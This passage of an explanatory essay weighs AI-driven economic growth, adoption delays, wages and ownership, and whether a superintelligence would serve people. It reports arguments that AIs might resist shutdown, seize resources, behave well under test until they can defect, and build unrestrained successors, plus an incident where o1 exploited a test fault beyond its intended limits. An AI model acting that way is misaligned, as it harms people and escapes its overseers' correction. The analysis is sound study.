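Jones and Tonetti also simulate futures in which automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. In their first case, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration.

In their second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. This couldn't happen in a real economy, which has limits on matter and energy that the model leaves out. The result means that growth keeps accelerating once the last weak link has gone. If 5% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks,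 which is 0.5% a year in the simulations.

These numbers depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, that advantage would fall to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

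Other critics object to using the past as a guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks causing the delay. He suggests adding digital workers to the model, since investment can increase their number. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that contains them.

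Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces nearly all of the disagreement to robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match ordinary human workers at general labour by about 2030, which would remove human labour as the weak link. The paper predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon wire a renovated building or run a kindergarten. The argument for the 2030 date extrapolates from AI's rapid gains on cognitive tests to physical tasks, but success on those tests doesn't show that a robot can rewire a house.

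Both sides agree that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do everything. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the main economic models and finds that this would happen under almost any standard assumptions if machines could replace labour and build more of themselves. The two sides disagree about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, and whether some tasks will always need people.

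### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms would profit from automating just under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with AI tools suggested savings of 27% on labour, or about 14% of total costs. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving in total costs gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

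Jones and Tonetti quote Acemoglu's estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment can't explain. They add that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates use the same basic method, so the tenfold difference shows how much the result depends on the estimated share of tasks and the saving on each.

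Binder objects that this kind of calculation in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, since AI can now do far more than the chatbots in those experiments. But Acemoglu was estimating what tools like those would do within a decade, so we can infer little about a superintelligence from his figure. It is still a useful warning that even an impressive tool adds little to the economy while firms use it for only a few tasks.

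### From invention to adoption

Firms can take decades to make good use of a technology that already works. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption remains slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

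Software companies offer an early test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams' work, reported in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks, and the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91%. Faros AI found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. It has a commercial interest in the subject, and its data can't show that AI caused the differences, but the pattern is what we would expect from Amdahl's law if AI sped up writing code but not checking it.

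Evidence from other occupations also suggests that change would be slow. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work alone for hours. Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

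In reply, Binder notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet, though trying a chatbot takes much less effort than reorganising a hospital. His better argument is that an employer could give work to an AI able to do a whole job, much as it would to a newly hired skilled worker, without redesigning the firm. Most of today's tools do only part of a job, so people have to fit the parts together.

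He also calls a few years of adoption "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But for someone who expects to stop working soon after AGI arrives, those years make up most of the wait between its arrival and the end of their working life.

### Regulation, permits and public consent

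Governments can also slow the change on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu list three methods:

- limiting or taxing very large training runs
- forbidding AI to do certain work, for example in courts or hospitals, without human supervision
- using copyright law to keep data from AI developers

A law of the second kind would turn a task that machines could do into a permanent weak link. Local rules can also slow the change, because mines, factories and power lines need permits, and neighbours often oppose these projects.

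Public consent may become harder to get as AI improves. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, since damage to one essential link can do great harm. Somebody might use a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system well before AI made anyone rich. Erdil and Besiroglu think that large, visible failures could frighten people into supporting strict controls.

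They still doubt that controls would hold for decades. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a given AI, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, plans and people abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up. Binder argues that competition would weaken restraint in the same way. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build next door. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base.

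England, however, was trying to stop other countries from using a technology, which is much harder than refusing it at home. Many countries have refused nuclear power for decades despite the electricity it could produce. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be closer to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties because they give their owners a large advantage. This competition would probably lead some country to build an automated economy, but it gives governments much less reason to let robots run schools and hospitals. The industrial explosion could therefore begin in one willing country long before everyone had a share of what it produced.

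### Which objections only cause delay

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year, and they weigh nine objections to it. Some of the obstacles they consider would lower the level that output eventually reaches, while others would only delay reaching it.

| Objection | Main effect if it is right | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
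| Regulation | Delay, or a lower level where a ban lasts | 10–33% |
| Inputs such as land that investment can't increase | Lower level | 10–33% |
| Slow automation of the hardest tasks | Delay | 10–33% |
| AI too unreliable to work unsupervised | Lower level until someone solves the problem | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | Slower growth | 1–10% |
| Statistics that miss the growth | No effect on actual output | Under 1% in any sense that matters |
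| Preference for services from people | Lower level, mostly in measured output | 1–10% |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | None in itself, but a general reason for doubt | 1–10% |
| Laws of physics | Lower level, but a very distant limit | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's percentages are judgements. If the objections were independent, and each of the likelier ones had a 20% chance of being right and each of the others 5%, the chance that all of them were wrong would be only about a third. But Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to be right or wrong together, because very capable AI would help with most of them. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

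In Trammell and Korinek's model, scarce land can lower output without stopping rapid growth. Long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by the share of income going to inputs that investment cannot increase. Today these inputs are mainly labour, with a share of about 67%, so productivity growth of 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If machines replaced labour and only a 5% share for land remained, the same 1% would support growth of 20%. This assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land. If they can't, land would eventually become a bottleneck itself.

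Delay can prevent explosive growth even if output eventually reaches a very high level. A ten-thousandfold increase spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic example, people must still do a quarter of all tasks, σ is 1/3 and output ends up eight times higher. Growth would average about 30% a year if that rise took eight years, but about 7% if it took 30. Jones similarly writes in his slides that a change can still have large effects if it takes 30 years instead of five.

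Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years once AI begins to affect growth noticeably. They also expect the gains to come late. If machines took over 1% of tasks each year, output would rise slowly at first and extremely fast near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappeared. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is almost identical for 75 years whether or not the economy eventually automates everything. A decade or two of modest growth would therefore be bad news for anyone hoping for rapid abundance, but it would not show whether full automation will eventually happen.

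## The case that a superintelligence would not aim at human abundance

Optimists and sceptics about speed disagree about when machines could do all the work, but both usually assume that the work would benefit people. Other researchers think a superintelligence might master every technology needed for human abundance and use it for other purposes.

A superintelligence could know how to build houses without wanting to house people. Human builders house strangers because the strangers pay them. A superintelligence with its own mines, factories and power stations might need nothing that people could offer in payment, so any reason to house them would have to come from its goals.

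### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the best-known argument that an intelligent agent need not have good goals. Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

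Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. An AI that could plan a city's food supply could use the same skills to plan a city-sized machine for calculating pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the claim, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

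The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A superintelligence devoted to human abundance is as possible as one devoted to calculating digits of pi. Bostrom thinks the second is probably easier to make, because human values are much more complicated. This argument was more persuasive when people pictured programmers writing an AI's goal by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model learns a great deal about human welfare early on, but it could know what people value without valuing the same things.

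### Why an unrelated goal still calls for energy and matter

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. It suggests that a superintelligence with strange goals wouldn't leave people alone, a possibility that orthogonality by itself allows.

Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any more games once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to take more computers, because they would improve its play. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that more space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal. Bostrom adds that even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to defend that region.

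Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument about resources into mathematical form. They illustrate it with a toy world called the Bit Universe, made up of several regions, each a row of cells. A cell holds 0, 1 or X, where X is disordered matter with no useful energy. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

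Suppose this world has a workshop containing 0000 and a home, where people live, containing 1100. The agent starts with no energy and scores one point for each 1 in the workshop. If it leaves the home alone, it has to burn two workshop cells to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the whole home, it can change all four workshop cells and score 4. An agent that gives the home no weight will burn it, even though it does not aim to harm the residents.

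| Value of each 1 in the home | Best plan | Workshop afterwards | Home afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn the whole home | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.25 | Burn the whole home | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.75 | Burn the home's 0s and one workshop cell | 111X | 11XX | 4.5 |

In the last row, the agent cares enough about the home to keep its 1s but burns the 0s, which the residents may have valued just as much. An AI that cared a little about people therefore might not protect them, and if it cared about the wrong feature of their lives, it would protect only that feature.

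Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without a region's resources, v a score it can reach elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that changes within the region could matter to it. If the region yields more than it takes to exploit, and

v > u + Δ

then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. In the example, u is 2, v is 4 and Δ is four times the value of each 1 in the home, so the condition holds whenever that value is below 0.5. The agent may take resources even when the condition fails, as it does in the last row.

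The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an AI could take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, and would spare Earth only if taking its resources used up more than it gained. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about ten times as much energy.

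Others, including Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, expect powerful AIs to behave ethically because trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an AI would trade as long as trading gained it more than force would. They think this would stop once the AI became much more powerful than all of humanity.

Their idealised agent always finds the best plan. A real AI would work with approximations, and the theorems don't establish when it would start to seize resources. The model also barely covers the case of several AIs of similar strength, which might restrain one another.

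### How much convergence can predict

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticises formal arguments of this kind. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Thorstad concludes that these arguments give no strong support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney takes a middle view. He asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do, and treats power roughly as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. When one position clearly offers more power than another, such an agent is more likely to choose it.

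Which of two options is better for an agent often depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first option, which guarantees success, over the second, which succeeds five times in six. An agent that values only one outcome should take the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

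This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain almost total power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence would describe an AI with a good chance of such power better than one among many competitors, where seeking power is risky. If he is right, the worry about motive is greatest in the fastest forecasts, in which one AI might get far ahead of everyone else. Bottlenecks that slowed the leader would give others time to catch up.

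### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AIs would resemble random ones. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a superintelligence built with present methods to have goals that nobody intended. They give their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements.

Training rewards an AI for what it does, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. A supplement on unintended goals gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up with a preference for bright colours, for smooth movements of its arm or for approving looks from the owner. Any of these would get the barn painted. If the AI became far more intelligent and could rearrange its surroundings, each preference might lead to a different outcome, which would not have to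 involve barns.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but sperm and egg banks now offer the chance of hundreds of offspring and few people take it. Evolution gave us desires that once led to reproduction, and we have since found other ways to satisfy them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement, compares AI developers to natural selection because developers train a model towards the behaviour they want without knowing what structures inside it produce that behaviour.

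Instrumental convergence then makes the unintended goals dangerous. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a trained AI would probably have many separate preferences, and that at least one would always benefit from a little more energy. People would be in the way because their bodies and surroundings contain useful matter and because they might try to stop the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone even if it is indifferent to human welfare rather than hostile. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up very little energy, but they expect the AI not to give up even that for something it does not want.

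An AI like this could still be enormously productive. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares imagines one that fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows because they satisfy some drive it acquired in training. It has every technology the optimists expect, but nobody is left to live on what it produces or to watch the shows.

### Would an easygoing AI be safer?

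Some people hope for an AI that uses a few gigawatts, does what we ask and then stops. Yudkowsky and Soares have three replies.

The first argument is that training for hard problems rewards persistence. When OpenAI trained its model o1 to answer difficult questions, it reinforced the chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. As a result, o1 learned to notice errors, go back and try another approach. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn as part of searching for a win. Making a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would take extra design. AI companies hope to cure cancer and ageing, and an AI that gave up easily would be no use for either.

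Their second reply is about competition. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. One ambitious AI would be enough to cause the harm, however many easygoing ones came before it.

The third reply concerns satisficers, agents that accept any result above some threshold. *Can we just make it lazy?* compares a satisficer to a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a hard-working servant, and has no objection to doing so because the servant gets the job done. Similarly, an AI content with "enough" might build an AI that is not, or make itself harder to satisfy.

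Bostrom describes a related problem with limited goals. An AI built to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would continue if it had nothing better to do and using the resources had no downside.

These replies are not equally convincing. The one about satisficers shows that a threshold does not rule out building a dangerous successor, but not that the AI would choose this over the many other plans that would also be good enough. Developers might also train an AI to avoid side effects and extra effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a large international project could attempt this at great expense. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which would fail as the AI became more intelligent and modified itself. They base this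 prediction on the difficulties researchers have had so far, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence. Soares was more hopeful in 2016, when he and Benson-Tilsen called research on AIs with limited ambitions "promising".

The arguments about persistence and competition are stronger, and they apply directly to the popular claim. An AI that did very little might be safe, but it would not rebuild the world's industry. Abundance requires an AI that pursues a huge project persistently without harming people, so making the AI lazy could not substitute for giving it good goals.

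### Would greater intelligence lead to better morals?

Some moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, expect a superintelligence to discover these facts and act on them, whatever goals its makers gave it. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, rejects this view but explains its appeal, which is that better reasoning should include better moral reasoning. As evidence he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence because many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were themselves targets of persecution and did not need unusual moral insight to oppose the Nazis.

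A better argument is that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its own goals are reasonable. To take over the world, it would need to master mathematics, science and logic, and it would probably understand moral philosophy better than any human. It would be strange if it never applied any of this to its own goals. Müller and Cannon, whom Dung discusses, point out that even people can question their goals.

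The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. The man makes no factual mistake, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. A realist can argue that a sufficiently rational mind would reject it, and would also see that paperclips are not worth more than people.

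Dung replies that an AI could know what is right and be able to reconsider its goals, yet have no reason to change them. Adopting a different goal is usually a mistake by the standard of its present one. If I want my football team to win, I shouldn't take a pill that would make me support the opposition.

Some realists deny that an AI could know what is right without being motivated to do it, because they think anyone who truly judges an act to be right must feel some pull towards doing it. Bostrom answers that an AI might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts fully. Such an AI could still run factories, even if a philosopher could call it irrational. Thinking harder would also not necessarily expose a moral error, because a repugnant moral view may be perfectly consistent, whereas a false theorem eventually leads to a contradiction.

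Philosophers have not settled these questions, and the realist argument is a fair reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain. But it supports expecting abundance only if objective moral facts exist, the AI discovers them and is moved by them, and they favour providing for people. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might make humanity extinct if that were the best thing to do. For example, if morality counts all welfare equally, it might favour other minds that need less energy to live well.

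### Can training make an AI care about people?

Other critics think developers can teach an AI to care about people, and that present methods already partly do this. Their argument does not rely on objective morality.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes this case in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky had cited the human love of ice cream as a desire that evolution never intended. Pope replies that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against wanting it, whereas developers can watch what a model does and penalise behaviour they dislike. Models also encounter human values directly in their training data, while early humans never encountered the idea of genetic fitness. On this view, training is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection, because the breeder has a purpose in mind and can correct the results.

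OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both include benefit to people at large among their purposes. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with this stated aim, but publishing the aim does not prove that the model has adopted it.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, describes a coding agent whose reward depends on the number of tests its program passes and on a score from another model. To predict how strongly training would favour a motive, Redwood first works out what that motive would lead the agent to do. A desire to write useful programs would often earn a high reward, but so would a desire simply to pass the tests. Training can favour one of these motives over the other only when they lead to different actions and the reward reflects the difference.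 Pope's corrections therefore work best on faults that developers can see.

The comparison with evolution is also less one-sided than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. People have invented contraception, but most parents still love their children. If training worked about as well as evolution did, an AI might end up with a distorted concern for people rather than none. That might not be good enough, because an AI that cared about smiling faces might keep the smiles and discard the rest, much as the agent in the Bit Universe kept only the 1s.

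### What the behaviour of present models can show

An incident in OpenAI's tests of an early version of o1 shows how a model can pursue a goal by an unintended route. Yudkowsky quotes the account from the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. The testers had asked o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program never started because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found that another mistake let it control the software running the test. It tried and failed to repair the program, then started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text.

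Yudkowsky treats this as an early sign of the persistence he expects in stronger systems. The model did what the testers had asked and ignored a limit they had never stated. As far as anyone can tell, it had no strange final goal. OpenAI reported that its wider systems remained secure. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company that had no part in their task.

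Such incidents are evidence that present training does not reliably make a model act as its developers intend, but they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. An AI that cared about human welfare might also take a forbidden shortcut, as well-meaning people sometimes do, and developers can use each failure they notice to improve the next model.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate pi and cooperates with people for as long as this helps it. It would behave well in every test until it was in a position where destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits. A model that cared about people would pass the same tests. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to examine the model's internal mechanisms or create situations in which it believed it could safely misbehave, though a very capable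 AI might recognise such situations as tests.

Evidence from current models is probably most useful for predicting their immediate successors, which developers will train in similar ways and can still correct. If models kept more closely to their intended goals as they became more capable over many generations, Pope's view would look more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that all of these models had behaved well while people could switch them off.

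## The case that owners would keep the output, and what would happen to work

If a superintelligence did exactly what its owners asked, whatever it produced would belong to them. Most people today get a share of what the economy produces because somebody pays them to work. If machines did the same work for less, people would need some other claim on the output.

### The owners' share

Economists divide a country's income between labour, which earns wages, and capital, meaning the buildings, machines and software whose owners earn profits and rent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. They think a shortage of workers explains why this share hasn't kept rising. Extra hammers are little use without more people to swing them, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers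 earn more.

Machines that need no workers would remove this check. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, total output is what people make plus what machines make, so

labour's share = people's output / (people's output + machines' output)

If people make 60 units of output and machines make 40, labour gets 60%. If machines then make a thousand times as much and people make the same as before, labour gets 60 units out of 40,060, or 0.15%. Wages have not fallen in this example, so workers can still buy what they could before, but the economy is 400 times richer.

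Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall so close to zero. Owners add machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the 3–5% a year that savers want for waiting to spend their money. Rapid AI progress makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that new ones must earn. If returns eventually fell below that level, capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht is right that capital's rising share need not reach 100%, but even 70% would make ownership far more important than it is now.

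Ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a house in Kansas City, for example, would earn nothing extra from a boom in robots. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality after full automation might reach 0.95 without redistribution. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

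Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive, but doing so would achieve little once robots could work anywhere.

### What would happen to wages

Workers could earn more even with a smaller share of a much larger output. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have different skills from existing workers, the two groups gain by trading, and the existing workers' total wages rise, although some individuals lose. As long as robots were an imperfect replacement for people, wages could rise quickly.

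This might not happen if firms stopped buying the equipment that makes workers productive and spent the money on robots, or if scarce land held wages down. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if natural resources receive 5% of income and only machines improve, wages keep rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people stays below 20. Most estimates for today's economy are below 1, well under that limit. But a robot that could do everything a person does would be a perfect substitute, with an infinite elasticity, and wages would then fall towards zero.

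Wages might also rise for years before they fell. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. Wages stay high while enough tasks still need people, because each remaining task becomes more valuable. They fall when machines can do almost every task. High wages in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about wages later on.

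### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in whatever job involves giving up the least valuable alternative. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives roughly this example. An hour of AI time produces $2,000 of value in electrical engineering or $1,000 in medicine, and a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Moving the AI into medicine would gain $1,000 there but lose $2,000 in engineering, so the AI should stay in engineering and the human should see the patients, even though the AI would be five times as productive as the doctor.

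This works only while AI time is scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why AIs would not stay in engineering. As the number of AIs grew, engineering would expand while medical care remained limited by the number of human doctors. Additional engineering would become less valuable and additional care more valuable, until using AIs for both was worthwhile.

At that point the price of AI time would limit the doctor's pay. An AI does in one hour the medical work that takes a human five, so a clinic would pay her at most a fifth as much per hour as it pays for the AI.

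| Price of an hour of AI time | Most a clinic would pay a human doctor per hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200, the full value of her work |
| $100 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 |

She has a comparative advantage in medicine in every row. In the last row she still has a job, but she cannot live on it if her food, rent and heating cost more than $2 for each hour she works.

Critics of the argument make the same point without the numbers. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that horses still work in entertainment, but there are far fewer of them than before the car. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that pay could fall below what people need to stay alive. A reader replying to *AGI will not make labor worthless*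 points out that about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet. Their poverty has many causes, but it shows that markets can leave people who work without enough to live well.

### Would scarce computing power protect wages?

Smith accepts that horses lost out, which he attributes to their having to compete with other users for city land and human care. He argues that people would be safer if AI were limited by something people don't need, and that computing power could be such a limit. As evidence that chips need much more than energy, he cites Rock's law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He adds that AI time would still be worth something however much of it there was, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

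*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* answers that Smith's model depends on simplifying assumptions that fail with very strong AI. Rock's law also supports him only weakly, because although chip factories have become more expensive, each new generation produces so much more computing power that the price of a calculation has fallen enormously.

In Restrepo's model, people in the long run earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. But if computing power and human skill are the only scarce things, total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo proves this with a thought experiment in which some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce what they always did. They would not accept less than that to work outside it.

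The proof fails if production also needs land and energy, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI companies for both. Each additional chip would produce less than the one before, and investors might keep adding chips until a chip earned little more than it cost. By Carl Shulman's figures, a chip that may do as much computation as a brain costs about 75 cents an hour to own and run. A worker whom one such chip could replace would then earn about $6 for an eight-hour day, twice the World Bank's $3 line for extreme poverty. If chips became ten times cheaper, the worker would earn 60 cents a day.

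No existing software makes one of these chips equal to a skilled worker, and manual work would also need a robot. Cheap machine labour would also lower the price of manufactured goods, so $6 might buy more of them than it does today, but land would not get cheaper. The machine labour that makes abundance possible would therefore reduce what people could earn by competing with it.

When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that high wages were possible rather than certain. He wrote that the main danger was AI taking the land and energy people need, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres. He mentioned the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expected governments to step in if lives were at stake, so his case depends partly on politics.

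### Owners who no longer need workers

Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, doubts that governments would still have the same reasons to step in. He argues that capital will matter more after AGI because money will buy results more reliably. Today even rich people can struggle to hire the best people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could have thousands of copies. Talented people who started without money would then lose their main advantage over those who had it.

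In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Laine extend this argument to governments. Industrial states needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and listen when they went on strike. A state that got its revenue and its army from machines would lose those reasons. Similarly, a ruler who can live on oil money has less need of a productive population. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable minerals to remain badly governed and unequal.

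Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Equatorial Guinea has exported oil since the 1990s under a president who took power in 1979, and many of its people are still poor. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, put the money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. In Qatar and Kuwait, ruling families give citizens secure public jobs and charge them no income tax, but the foreign workers who make up most of the population don't share these benefits.

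So rulers who don't need their people's taxes sometimes look after them anyway. Norway's record suggests that it helps a lot to have fair institutions before the oil money arrives, although a few countries can't prove a general rule. The Gulf states suggest that people could live comfortably on an automated economy without any say in how it is run. But every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Trammell and Patel warn that a robotic army would make revolts much easier to suppress.

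*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence even if nobody set out to take it from them and every AI obeyed its owner. Companies serve people partly because people are their customers and workers, and governments do so partly because they need people's taxes and cooperation. AI could gradually replace people in all these roles, and each replacement could look sensible on its own. The companies that gained would have more money to influence laws and public opinion, which could lead to further replacement.

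Trammell and Patel disagree that democracy must fail when labour loses its value. They think political power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which new weapons may give to many people, so owners might still need other people's consent. This is hardly reassuring, since a society in which many people could release a virus would have other reasons to watch its citizens closely. More hopefully, they compare political power to physical fitness, which was once a by-product of work. When work stopped keeping people fit, those who wanted to stay fit had to go to the gym, and citizens might likewise have to deliberately build institutions that preserve their power.

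### How small a share would be enough

Optimists answer that the economy might grow so large that a tiny share of it could support everyone. Suppose the world's output is $120 trillion a year and the goal is to give each of eight billion people $75,000 a year, somewhat less than current output per person in the United States. This would cost $600 trillion a year.

| Size of the world economy | Annual output | Share needed to give everyone $75,000 |
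|---|---|---|
| Today's | $120 trillion | 500% |
| 10 times larger | $1,200 trillion | 50% |
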